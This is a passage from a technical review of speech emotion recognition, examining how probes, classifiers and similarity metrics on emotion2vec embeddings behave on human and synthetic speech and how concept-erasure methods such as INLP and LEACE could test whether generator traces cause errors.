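Some of the high scores are probably inflated. For RAVDESS and SAVEE, Ma and colleagues split the clips at random, so the classifier trained on the same actors it was tested on, and RAVDESS has only two sentences. For IEMOCAP, they held out one session at a time, each with two speakers who appear in no other session. The IEMOCAP score is therefore a better guide to accuracy on new voices, although emotion2vec had been pretrained on those recordings without labels. Using the test speaker to choose the model also raised the score. In a version that held out one speaker at a time, plain accuracy was 77.64 per cent when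 the model was chosen using the test speaker and 72.94 per cent when it was chosen using a different speaker.

People are not very good at this task either. In *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, Cao, Cooper and colleagues (2017) had 2,443 participants each rate 90 clips, 30 of them with sound only. Participants recognised the intended emotion 40.9 per cent of the time from sound alone and 63.6 per cent of the time with both sound and video. Guessing among the six emotions would give 16.7 per cent. For *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, the rate from sound alone was 60 per cent.

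Probes can exceed these rates. A classifier that Ge and colleagues trained on frozen emotion2vec embeddings labelled 78.43 per cent of human CREMA-D clips correctly, almost twice the listeners' rate. Unlike the listeners, it had trained on labelled clips from the same collection, so it could learn how those actors tend to portray fear or disgust.

The two figures may also refer to different labels. CREMA-D has one label for the emotion the actor intended and others for what listeners perceived. *The False Resonance*, by Tsai and colleagues, uses a selection in which 3,897 of the collection's 7,442 clips count as neutral. That is far more than the sixth that an even split across the six emotions would give, so those labels probably come from listeners. If Ge and colleagues used such labels too, a classifier that always answered "neutral" would score about 52 per cent. Listeners' recognition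 rates are still useful, because they show how clearly a clip conveys its label to someone who doesn't know the collection.

### Wrong labels and disputed ones

Suppose that a share q of the test clips express the emotion on their label, and the rest express one of the other K − 1 emotions at random. A probe that identifies the expressed emotion with accuracy a then gets a measured accuracy of

a·q + (1 − a)(1 − q) / (K − 1)

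With seven emotions, a = 0.9 and q = 0.65, this comes to 59 per cent. A very good probe could therefore have produced the score on emotion2vec if about a third of the clips did not express the emotion they were labelled with.

A failure rate of a third is realistic for unfiltered synthetic speech. In *EME-TTS* (2025), a study of emphasis in emotional speech synthesis, listeners recognised the intended emotion in an average of 67 per cent of the system's clips, ranging from 32 to 82 per cent across emotions. CosyVoice 2 had trouble producing anger and sadness in the mode tested there. Ge and colleagues' annotators removed synthetic clips that failed to convey the intended emotion, so q should be well above 0.65 for their probe. It is probably still below 1, because the annotators knew which emotion to listen for.

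Other clips have no single correct label. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity*, had five listeners compare two synthetic clips with a human reference and choose the one closer in emotion, or call them equal. The listeners reached no majority in 176 of 848 test comparisons (21 per cent). Naming an emotion is a different task, but it probably would not produce much more agreement.

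A researcher can avoid forcing one label on a disputed clip by training the probe on the shares of listeners who chose each emotion. The probe then minimises

−Σ_k q_k log p_k

averaged over the clips, where q_k is the share that chose emotion k and p_k is the probe's probability for it. Tsai and colleagues used this loss for their listeners' comparisons. For a clip that three listeners call angry and two call disgusted, the ideal probe would give anger 60 per cent and disgust 40, and get no penalty beyond the one that the disagreement makes unavoidable.

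### Other layers and other ways of combining frames

Moving the probe to another layer may improve accuracy less for emotion than for some other properties. Chiu and colleagues found that emotion accuracy stayed fairly stable from the first layer to the last in general speech encoders, while speaker accuracy dipped in the middle of several large ones. However, the many neutral clips in their collection may have reduced the differences between layers, and emotion2vec was not among the encoders they discuss. Probing each layer on Ge and colleagues' clips would take little compute and be more informative.

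The choice of clip summary can matter more. On IEMOCAP, Ma and colleagues got 71.79 per cent accuracy with emotion2vec's ordinary frames, but only 62.77 per cent with the extra vectors pretrained to summarise the whole clip. Using both gave 71.37 per cent, so adding the summary vectors did not improve accuracy.

A probe on averaged frames can also miss information about emotion that the frames contain. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) compares logistic regression probes on the averaged outputs of Whisper and of a bridge, a module that converts Whisper's output into input for a language model. On speakers absent from training, accuracy was 57.6 per cent for Whisper and 66.8 per cent for the bridge, against 23.7 per cent for always naming the most frequent emotion.

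The bridge computes its vectors from Whisper's frames, so the vectors can't contain information about the recording that the frames lack. The extra nine points must come from information about emotion that the probe on Whisper's average didn't use. Averaging may have removed that information or left it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Or the probe may need fewer training clips to learn from the bridge's vectors. The 57.6 per cent therefore measures how well one probe did on the average of Whisper's frames, not how much information about emotion the frames contain.

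### A nonlinear classifier on the same encoder

The best evidence on whether emotion2vec loses the emotion in synthetic speech comes from the classifier that scored 78.43 per cent on human CREMA-D. It is a small nonlinear network on top of frozen emotion2vec. Ge and colleagues trained it on human speech from five collections, including CREMA-D, and on synthetic versions of two of them, IEMOCAP and TESS, generated with CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio. The training data included no synthetic version of CREMA-D.

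| Synthetic test clips | Generators | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio | 89.20 |
| TESS | CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio | 88.27 |
| CREMA-D | CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio | 32.77 |
| CREMA-D | four systems absent from training | 49.38 |

The known conditions in the first two rows average 88.73 per cent. On human speech the same classifier averaged 73.14 per cent over five collections, and on human IEMOCAP it scored 71.13 per cent, 18 points less than on the synthetic version. Ge and colleagues had filtered only the synthetic clips for clear expression, and a generator probably expresses sadness more uniformly than ten actors do. But for these clips at least, emotion2vec's embeddings contain enough information to predict the emotion label most of the time, which rules out the simplest form of the missing-information explanation.

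#### Could repetition explain the high scores?

Class imbalance explains little of the 89.20 per cent accuracy on synthetic IEMOCAP. Ge and colleagues report accuracies for individual emotions from a related experiment, and these are consistent with a test set of 361 clips, 185 of them neutral. Always answering "neutral" on such a set would score 51 per cent. In that experiment, a classifier trained only on synthetic speech also scored 89.20 per cent, and its balanced accuracy, which weights each emotion equally, works out at 85.8 per cent.

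Repeated sentences are a more serious concern for IEMOCAP, where the words often fit the emotion. Each synthetic clip has the same words and label as a human clip. Unless both versions were put in the same part of the split, the classifier may have been trained on the human version and tested on the synthetic one. Because emotion2vec strongly encodes wording, the classifier could then predict the label by recognising the sentence rather than the emotion in the voice.

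The words in TESS can't reveal the emotion, but because the clips repeat the same phrase, the classifier may have learned only how CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio say "Say the word" in each emotion. If CosyVoice 2 copied its voices from TESS, it had only two voices. If a few emotional recordings served as references for many clips, those clips might share a background noise or a voice quality that reveals the label.

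Tests between human and synthetic speech fit the idea that wording helps classifiers recognise emotion on IEMOCAP. A classifier trained only on human speech had a balanced accuracy of 52.9 per cent on synthetic IEMOCAP, or 0.37 after correction for chance. Training on synthetic clips and testing on human IEMOCAP gave a corrected score of 0.41. On TESS, where the words give no clue to the emotion, both corrected scores were below 0.02. However, IEMOCAP also has more voices and fewer emotions than TESS, and either difference might have made transfer easier.

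The score of 88.73 per cent therefore probably overestimates accuracy on new voices and sentences. It is still good evidence that the embeddings contain information about emotion, especially on TESS.

#### The drop on CREMA-D

CREMA-D is the better test of whether the classifier learned a general rule for emotion, and accuracy there fell by 39 to 56 points. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 296 and 962 clips, which give margins of error of about five and three points, too small for chance to explain the fall. Both scores are above the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing among six equally common emotions, so some of what the classifier learned did transfer.

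Weak expression doesn't explain most of the fall either, because annotators had checked these clips too. Ge and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a language model that accepts audio, on the same mixture of human and synthetic speech. It labelled 68.92 per cent of the clips from the known generators correctly, compared with 32.77 per cent for the emotion2vec classifier. The sentences in CREMA-D recur with different emotions, so the extra accuracy probably came from emotional cues in the sound that the emotion2vec classifier missed. It is still unclear whether frozen emotion2vec had discarded those cues or the small network had learned the wrong rule.

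### One code for emotion or several

Suppose that emotion, generator and collection each shift the embedding independently:

e = m + a_k + g_j + c_s + noise

Here m is the overall average, a_k the shift for emotion k, g_j the shift for generator j and c_s the shift for collection s. Under this model, a classifier could learn to ignore g_j and c_s, and a new combination of a known generator and a known collection would be no harder than a familiar one. Synthetic CREMA-D from CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio is such a combination. The classifier scored 32.77 per cent on it, so either the shifts do not simply add up or the classifier learned narrower rules than this model allows.

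In the opposite case, each generator has its own code. Take two generators and embeddings of two numbers:

| Generator | Angry | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| B | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the clips come from two generators, A and B. The first number is positive for angry clips and negative for sad ones if they come from A, and the reverse if they come from B. The second is positive for A and negative for B. No straight line separates the angry clips from the sad ones, and logistic regression trained on equal numbers of all four groups learns weights of zero and performs at chance. A separate linear probe for each generator would classify every clip correctly, as would a nonlinear classifier that multiplies the two numbers and answers "angry" when the product is positive. But that rule would not help with a third generator that encodes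 emotion in its own way.

The published scores follow the same general pattern, with a mediocre linear probe, a good nonlinear classifier in known conditions and poor results outside them. This is only suggestive, because the linear probe and the nonlinear classifier used different clips and probably different generators. Fitting both to the same data, along with one linear probe per generator, would show how much of the gap comes from separate codes for each generator.

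The classifier scored 17 points higher on the four unseen systems than on the two in its training data, which doesn't fit the idea that new generators are the main difficulty. The unseen systems included two commercial ones from OpenAI, and their clips may have been easier to classify. Clearer expression is an unlikely reason, though, because the fine-tuned Qwen model did worse on those clips, with 57.07 per cent.

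The classifier may instead have recognised CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio and applied rules that worked for their TESS and IEMOCAP clips but caused errors on their CREMA-D clips. It may have treated speech from unfamiliar systems more like human speech, for which it had learned a good rule from the real CREMA-D recordings. Adversarial training can help test this guess because it hides the generator from the classifier.

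### Why close embeddings need not share an emotion

Emotion may have almost no influence on which embeddings are similar, even if a probe classifies it perfectly. *The False Resonance* shows this most clearly in a CREMA-D test that compared each reference clip with two others, one with the same emotion but a different sentence, and one with the same sentence but a different emotion. The same-emotion clip was closer to the reference in emotion2vec's embeddings only 3.38 per cent of the time.

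Suppose that each embedding, after subtraction of the dataset's average, is the sum of a text part t, a speaker part s and an emotion part a, at right angles to one another. Suppose also that the text parts all have the same length, and likewise the emotion parts. All embeddings then have the same length too, so the cosine depends only on the dot product. The reference has parts t, s and a. The same-emotion clip has a new sentence, t′, and the other clip has a new emotion, a′. The difference between their dot products with the reference is

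½|a − a′|² − ½|t − t′|²

The same-emotion clip wins only if the gap between the emotions is larger than the gap between the sentences.

For example, suppose one dimension encodes anger as +1 and sadness as −1, the text parts have length 3 and point in unrelated directions, and the shared speaker part has length 2. The cosine with the reference is then 5/14 = 0.36 for the clip with the same emotion and 12/14 = 0.86 for the clip with the same text, so picking the clip with the higher cosine would always give the wrong emotion. A linear probe can put all its weight on the emotion dimension. If clips vary there with a standard deviation of 0.2, the probe will make fewer than one error per million clips.

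Tsai and colleagues likewise attribute the contrast to a classifier's trained layers, which can suppress information about the speaker and wording. They suspect that emotion2vec's sensitivity to wording comes from data2vec.

The two measures can rank encoders in opposite order. On IEMOCAP, Ma and colleagues' classifier scored 71.79 per cent with emotion2vec, compared with 64.92 for HuBERT and 63.43 for wav2vec 2.0, two general speech encoders. On CREMA-D, the test of whether embedding distances reflect emotion, with the competing sentence included, gave 3.38 per cent for emotion2vec, 28.46 for HuBERT and 50.62 for wav2vec 2.0.

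On MSP-Improv, a collection of acted conversations, emotion2vec scored 49.84 per cent even when all three clips had the same speaker and sentence, so wording isn't the only problem. The fine-tuned versions of emotion2vec scored 60.00 to 69.32 per cent there, but only 50.10 to 53.48 per cent with a competing sentence and 51.92 to 57.82 per cent with a competing speaker. Training with emotion labels had made emotion only about as influential as wording. Similarity was also nearly unrelated to how much two clips differed in arousal (the energy of the emotion) or valence (its pleasantness).

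#### Agreement with listeners

To compare the metric with human perception, the same study used 400 sets of a human reference and two synthetic clips from different generators. Five researchers chose the clip that better matched the reference's emotion, and the test included only sets on which at least four agreed. Cosine similarity from the fine-tuned versions matched the researchers' choice in 52.25 to 65.00 per cent of cases. The margin of error is about five points, so the lowest score is indistinguishable from chance, even though people found these cases easy.

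The two synthetic clips always had the same words and copied the same voice, so the wording can't have favoured either one, and the speaker could have done so only if the copying was imperfect. The clips always came from different generators. The traces these generators left in the audio may partly explain the poor agreement, but the study did not test this.

In the original emotion2vec, agreement fell from 58.0 per cent at the first of the eight main Transformer layers to 45.0 per cent at the last. A competing sentence reduced the accuracy of the emotion comparisons to below 20 per cent on MSP-Improv. These results don't establish that the deeper layers "actively suppress" emotional features, as Tsai and colleagues conclude. In the example with text parts of length 3, making the text parts longer would worsen the cosine comparison without changing the emotion dimension or the probe's accuracy.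 Only a probe on each layer could show whether the emotion itself becomes harder to decode.

#### Repairing the distance

If the embedding contains emotion but other information outweighs it, learning to reweight the embedding should improve the metric. Tsai and colleagues tried this with the listeners' comparisons of synthetic clips. They froze a WavLM encoder already trained to rate emotion, learned projections of its layers from 2,974 comparisons, and then computed cosine similarity as before. On 635 test comparisons with a clear preference, agreement with listeners rose from 64.25 to 74.96 per cent.

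The test used references from a different collection, and every comparison included a clip from a generator absent from training. The learned projection therefore works at least partly across collections and generators. This is some evidence for a shared code, although the failures on CREMA-D suggest otherwise, and it comes from a different encoder and an easier task with only two choices.

For emotion2vec, ordinary cosine similarity agreed with listeners in 65.51 per cent of the comparisons. Learned projections of its frozen layers raised this to 68.82 per cent when trained to predict valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the speaker sounds), but only to 66.46 per cent when trained to name the emotion. The classifier's own hidden layer reached 62.20 per cent, which is lower than ordinary cosine similarity without any training. A classifier can label mild and furious anger correctly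 without preserving the difference between them, but a listener comparing two angry clips relies on that difference.

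## Tests of whether a decodable factor affects emotion recognition

A factor that a probe detects easily in an embedding can have no effect on an emotion classifier that uses the same embedding, because the probe and the classifier have different weights. To find out whether the vocoder affects emotion recognition, researchers have to change it, in the audio or in the embedding, and see whether the predicted emotion changes.

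### Information that a network keeps but doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can decode a property that does not help a network with its task. They studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some only on past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. In one typical design, a probe still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

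Most of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent with either kind of training data. An emotion classifier on frozen emotion2vec similarly inherits everything that pretraining left in the embeddings, useful or not.

Speech models can fail to use emotional information in their hidden states. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five such models to choose among four emotions. On average, the models were correct 47.4 per cent of the time, while a linear probe on the hidden state used to produce the answer scored 75.2 per cent on new speakers.

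To test whether the extra information affected the answers, Peng and Nuchged paired clips that had the same speaker and words but different emotions, and copied part of one clip's hidden state into the other's. Copying the directions that correspond to the answer options changed 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more answers than copying random directions. Copying the remaining directions that best predicted emotion added at most 2.1 points. They copied only four directions at a time, so emotion information spread over many directions might still affect the answers.

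Other emotional information does affect the output. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026), switching off the neurons selective for one emotion lowered recognition of that emotion more than of others. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had only mild effects.

A probe's weights don't reveal which directions a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's internal state into thousands of features and removed small sets of them. Over five runs, removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed an average of 10.5 per cent of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 5.9 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1.0 per cent.

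A low probe score also does not prove that a factor has no effect on a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision models that count objects. Replacing some of their middle-layer states changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those states.

### Replacing the stages of synthesis one by one

Ge and colleagues tested the stages of synthesis by changing the audio. They fed real data into CosyVoice 2 at different points, so that some versions of a TESS clip passed through only the vocoder and others through more of the generator. The table shows emotion recognition accuracy when the original human clip also served as the reference recording:

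| Version of the clip | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Human recording | 83.93 |
| Real spectrogram, then vocoder | 82.43 |
| Real speech tokens, then flow matching and vocoder | 84.07 |
| Tokens predicted from text, then flow matching and vocoder | 34.57 |
| Predicted tokens, weakly expressed clips removed | about 50 |

The exact percentages correspond to whole numbers of clips if the test used 1,400 or 2,800 clips, which is half or all of TESS. The margin of error would then be about two points or less. The 1.5-point loss from the vocoder may be small but real, or it may be chance, but the 49.5-point loss when the language model predicts the tokens is too large to be chance. Ge and colleagues repeated the test with IndexTTS 2 and again found that token prediction caused most of the loss.

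The vocoder is easy to decode, with a probe accuracy of 96.25 per cent, but it lowers the emotion classifier's accuracy only slightly. It might still change individual predictions. If the vocoder corrected nearly as many errors as it caused, it could have affected up to a third of the clips without changing average accuracy much. Each copy has a human original, so the changed predictions would be easy to count.

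Similarity metrics may also be more sensitive than accuracy. Copy synthesis lowered the speaker similarity scores of human recordings in Du and colleagues' tests, and it could also lower emotion similarity scores without changing the predicted emotion.

The reference recording could have raised accuracy in the version with real tokens, because flow matching can copy some of the recording's emotion. Ge and colleagues therefore also tried half of the original clip, a clip from the other TESS actress, and a clip from a RAVDESS speaker as references. Averaged over all four references, flow matching reduced accuracy slightly more than the vocoder did, but its effect was still small. Ge and colleagues don't say whether the other speakers' clips expressed the same emotion. With predicted tokens, accuracy was about 30 per cent overall and fell as the references became less like the original.

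#### Does token prediction change the emotion?

The real tokens come from an actress's performance and preserve much of her timing and delivery. When the language model predicts tokens from text, it produces a new performance, which may express the emotion more weakly or differently. The experiment shows at which stage accuracy falls, but not whether it falls because an artefact misleads the classifier or because the emotion itself has changed.

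Ge and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between predicted and real tokens. Weak emotional expression must explain part of it, since filtering raised accuracy. The rest could come from artefacts, from anger or fear that sounds different from the actresses', or from annotators who were too lenient because they knew the intended emotion.

Listeners could help separate these explanations by naming the emotion in the real-token and predicted-token clips without knowing which is which. If their accuracy fell as much as the classifier's on the predicted-token clips, the language model would be expressing the emotion badly. If it barely fell, the classifier would be missing emotion that listeners can hear.

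The experiment also tested the vocoder only on real spectrograms, so its effect could be larger in normal use, when it receives predicted ones.

### Changing the speaker in deepfake detectors

Changing one factor in a recording without changing others is difficult, as a recent test of deepfake detectors illustrates. The detectors are trained on clips of real speakers and synthetic clips, so a detector could learn to associate certain voices with the synthetic label. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (Dar and Ross, 2026) introduced a score intended to measure how much a detector depends on the speaker's voice for each clip.

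The score starts from the detector's estimated probability p that the clip is synthetic. Dar and Ross convert it to log-odds, ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)), and compute ten altered probabilities,

p_i = σ(ℓ + 5·c_i)

Here c_i is the cosine similarity between the clip and another speaker, computed with a separate speaker encoder, and σ converts log-odds back to a probability. The sensitivity score is the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the ten values.

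This calculation changes neither the audio nor the detector's internal state. Two detectors that give a clip the same probability get the same sensitivity score, even if only one of them responds to the speaker. The score is also larger near p = 0.5, where small changes in log-odds alter the probability most, and that alone would make it a good predictor of errors. For AASIST, the sensitivity score separated errors from correct decisions with an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.936 for closeness to p = 0.5 alone.

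Dar and Ross therefore also changed the audio. For each of two detectors, they took 500 human clips that the detector had classified correctly, half with the highest sensitivity scores and half with the lowest, and converted them to another speaker's voice. AASIST's probability changed by an average of 0.107 in the high-scoring half and 0.0056 in the low-scoring half, a ratio of 19. For RawNet2, a detector that works on the raw waveform, the ratio was 31.

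These ratios don't show that the detectors depend more on the speaker in the high-scoring clips. A small change in log-odds changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.21 at p = 0.3 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, so the same small change in log-odds would move a score of 0.3 about 21 times as far as a score of 0.01. Reporting the changes in log-odds would remove this effect.

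Voice conversion also turns a human recording into synthetic speech, so a good detector should respond to the converted clip whichever voice it imitates. The missing control is to convert each clip to its own speaker's voice, as Kato did with Seed-VC. Comparing those clips with clips converted to a new voice would isolate the effect of changing the speaker. Dar and Ross call their results "consistent with — not proof of" reliance on identity.

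### Training a classifier to hide the generator

Researchers can also change the representation instead of the audio. Ge and colleagues used gradient reversal, which trains a network to recognise emotion while making another label hard to predict. They passed the frozen emotion2vec embedding through a small trainable network and fed its output h to two classifiers, one for emotion and one for a nuisance factor such as the vocoder.

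The nuisance classifier learns to reduce its own error, L_nuisance. A gradient reversal layer leaves h unchanged on the way to this classifier but flips the sign of the training signal on the way back. The network that produces h therefore learns to minimise

L_emotion − λ·L_nuisance

where λ sets the strength of the reversal. It keeps features that help the emotion classifier and changes those that help the nuisance classifier, which in turn adapts to the new h.

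They hid authenticity, the vocoder or the generator, each with and without balancing the classes in every training batch. The training and test clips were those of the earlier experiment with the unmodified classifier, in which CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio were the known generators. The table gives emotion accuracy in per cent, with the human and familiar synthetic results averaged over collections:

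| Hidden factor | Human speech | Familiar synthetic speech | Synthetic CREMA-D, known generators | Synthetic CREMA-D, unseen generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 88.7 | 32.8 | 49.4 |
| Authenticity | 71.5 | 84.2 | 47.3 | 50.2 |
| Vocoder | 70.9 | 84.8 | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Generator | 71.2 | 82.6 | 41.2 | 43.9 |
| Authenticity, balanced | 71.4 | 88.9 | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| Vocoder, balanced | 70.6 | 86.2 | 44.9 | 46.8 |
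| Generator, balanced | 71.5 | 87.4 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

Ge and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training did not improve generalization holds only for unseen generators. On those, the best of the six settings scored 0.8 points above the unmodified classifier and the other five scored 1.9 to 5.5 points below it. On new texts from known generators, accuracy rose in all six settings, from 32.77 per cent to as much as 51.35 per cent.

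All six improvements are measured against the same unmodified classifier, so the gains are less certain than their number suggests. If that classifier's training run happened to go badly, every alternative would look better. The table also gives some indication of how much results vary between runs. Training used only two generators. Assuming that human speech is always one class, the vocoder labels must match the generator labels if the generators use different vocoders, or the authenticity labels if they share one. Hiding the vocoder is therefore the same experiment as hiding either the generator or authenticity. Yet without balancing, its result on the new texts differs from the matching experiment's by 10 or 4 points, depending on which one matches.

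The average gain of 13 points is still probably real. It also fits the earlier guess that the unmodified classifier applied special rules to the two known generators. With a factor hidden, the gap between known and unseen generators shrank from 17 points to less than 5, as expected if the classifier no longer applied those rules.

The lack of a gain on unseen generators is not surprising, because the nuisance classifier learns only the traces of the systems in the training data. h is therefore not trained to remove a different trace left by IndexTTS 2 or GLM-4-Voice.

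#### Was the factor really hidden?

The nuisance classifier's loss rose, and Ge and colleagues infer from this that the training was hiding the factor. This is weak evidence, because that one classifier may have failed to keep up with changes in h. They do not report training a new probe on h afterwards.

For two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If the network reverses the direction that distinguishes human from synthetic speech, the nuisance classifier may give the correct answer a probability of only 0.1, which raises its loss to 2.3. A new probe could still recover the information with weights of the opposite sign.

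Experiments on text show that this problem occurs in practice. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that on most of their datasets, adversarial training left about as much of the unwanted concept as ordinary training did. Ash's invariant head for sound effects may also have left enough information for a probe to tell real clips from synthetic ones.

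Gradient reversal also trains a different classifier. Better accuracy afterwards suggests that the original classifier relied on the hidden factor, but the new one may have improved for another reason, such as less overfitting. A more direct test keeps the original classifier fixed and removes the factor from its input.

### Erasing a factor from the embedding

Amnesic probing does this. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from the internal vectors of BERT, a text encoder that predicts words, and measured how well it still predicted them. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a linear probe and deletes the direction it relies on. For a two-class probe with weights w of length 1, the new embedding is

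e′ = e − (w·e)w

INLP then fits another probe to the result, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does much better than always choosing the most common class.

Deleting directions can do harm whatever they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random ones:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before (%) | After deleting the property (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
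|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Deleting the part of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions, so BERT evidently used it. For grammatical relations, INLP deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94 to 7 per cent. Random deletion did almost as much damage, so this fall is not strong evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations.

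#### Erasure with the smallest change

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes far fewer directions. It uses the fact that the average of a linear score over a class equals the score of the class's mean embedding. If all classes have the same mean, no linear score differs between them on average, and the best linear predictor under any convex loss, such as logistic loss, is a constant. The reverse also holds, so equal class means are both necessary and sufficient for linear erasure.

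LEACE achieves this with

r(e) = e − W⁺PW(e − ē)

W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the directions in which the rescaled class means differ, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and ē is the average embedding. Among all linear maps with a constant term that make the class means equal, this one changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance.

In the earlier example with one narrow dimension for authenticity, LEACE would set that dimension to its average in every clip and leave the other 767 unchanged. The accuracy of linear probes for authenticity would fall from 99.8 per cent to chance. For a label with K classes, LEACE deletes at most K − 1 directions.

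The guarantee covers only linear predictors and only the clips used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to image embeddings of faces and tested whether classifiers could recover the erased attributes. Linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as guaranteed, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new images. Small neural networks still reached 0.86 to 0.90. A nonlinear emotion classifier could therefore still use a vocoder's trace after LEACE.

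#### What goes wrong when the labels are correlated

If one vocoder occurs mostly with angry clips, erasing vocoder information from the embeddings can also damage emotion information. Kumar and colleagues proved that a linear probe may give weight to features of a correlated label even when the features of its own label suffice for perfect accuracy.

Suppose the first number in an embedding is positive for anger and negative for sadness, the second represents the vocoder, and the emotion classifier uses only the first. A clean vocoder probe would have weights (0, 1), but a correlation between emotion and vocoder in the training data gives it weights (0.6, 0.8). INLP then turns the angry clip (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24), which the classifier labels sad, and the angry clip (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2), which it labels angry. The classifier's output now depends on the vocoder, although it didn't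 before the erasure. A researcher would see accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that the classifier had already been using the vocoder.

LEACE has a similar problem when vocoder and emotion are correlated, because part of the difference between vocoder means then comes from emotion. He et al. measured this effect on chest X-rays, where a chest tube often accompanies a collapsed lung. Erasing information about the tube reduced the AUC of a linear probe for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUC for detecting the tube fell only from 0.870 to 0.771, so the tube was still detectable.

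They then equalised the means separately within each diagnosis. The AUC for detecting the collapsed lung stayed at 0.865, and the AUC for detecting the tube within a diagnosis was 0.767, about the same as before.

Using equal numbers of clips for every combination of vocoder and emotion removes the correlation between the two, but ordinary LEACE can still miss some of the vocoder's effect. If a vocoder shifts angry clips by +1 along some direction and sad clips by −1, its average shift is zero, so LEACE leaves the shifts in place. Erasing vocoder information separately within each emotion would remove them.

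### An erasure test for emotion2vec

The existing results do not show whether the generator's trace in emotion2vec causes the classifier's errors on synthetic speech. An erasure test could answer this for the linear part of the trace. It would require an emotion classifier trained on human speech, with its weights fixed, and the balanced dataset of human and synthetic clips with matched speakers and sentences.

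The researcher fits LEACE on some of the speakers, making the human and synthetic means equal within each emotion, and applies it to the other speakers. This deletes at most seven directions, one for each emotion. If the label were the generator instead, with human speech and six generators, LEACE would delete at most 42 directions, six for each emotion. The 240 clips per emotion and generator in the earlier example would be too few to estimate each 768-dimensional mean precisely.

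The choice of constant in the formula can affect the test. Ordinary LEACE moves human and synthetic clips to a common average, which could disturb a classifier trained on unaltered human speech. The theorem behind LEACE allows any constant, so the researcher can replace ē with the human average and move the synthetic clips to that instead. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, had to drop LEACE's centring step in speech language models because an average computed from audio made the models collapse when generating text.

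Several checks have to accompany the result:

- New linear and nonlinear probes, fitted after the erasure, should no longer detect authenticity on new clips with the same emotion.
- A new emotion probe should do about as well as before, or the erasure has removed emotion too.
- Deleting the same number of random directions should have little effect. Since directions differ greatly in how much they vary, some of the random sets should also match the erased ones in variance.
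- Erasing emotion itself should bring the classifier close to chance, which confirms that the method can affect its output.

If accuracy on synthetic speech then rose from near chance towards the level for human speech, the trace would have been causing the errors. If accuracy stayed low, the cause would have to be how the synthetic speech expresses emotion or a nonlinear trace that LEACE can't remove. If accuracy fell while the new emotion probe was unaffected, the erased directions would have been helping the classifier.

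Repeating the procedure with copy-synthesised clips would test the vocoder's effect alone. The stage-by-stage experiment suggests that erasing the vocoder's trace should change accuracy by only one or two percentage points, so a much larger change would cast doubt on the erasure.

Differences in emotional intensity are the hardest problem. If the synthetic anger is weaker than the human anger, their mean embeddings differ partly along the direction that represents anger, so the eraser would remove some of that direction too. Matching human and synthetic clips on rated intensity would reduce this risk.
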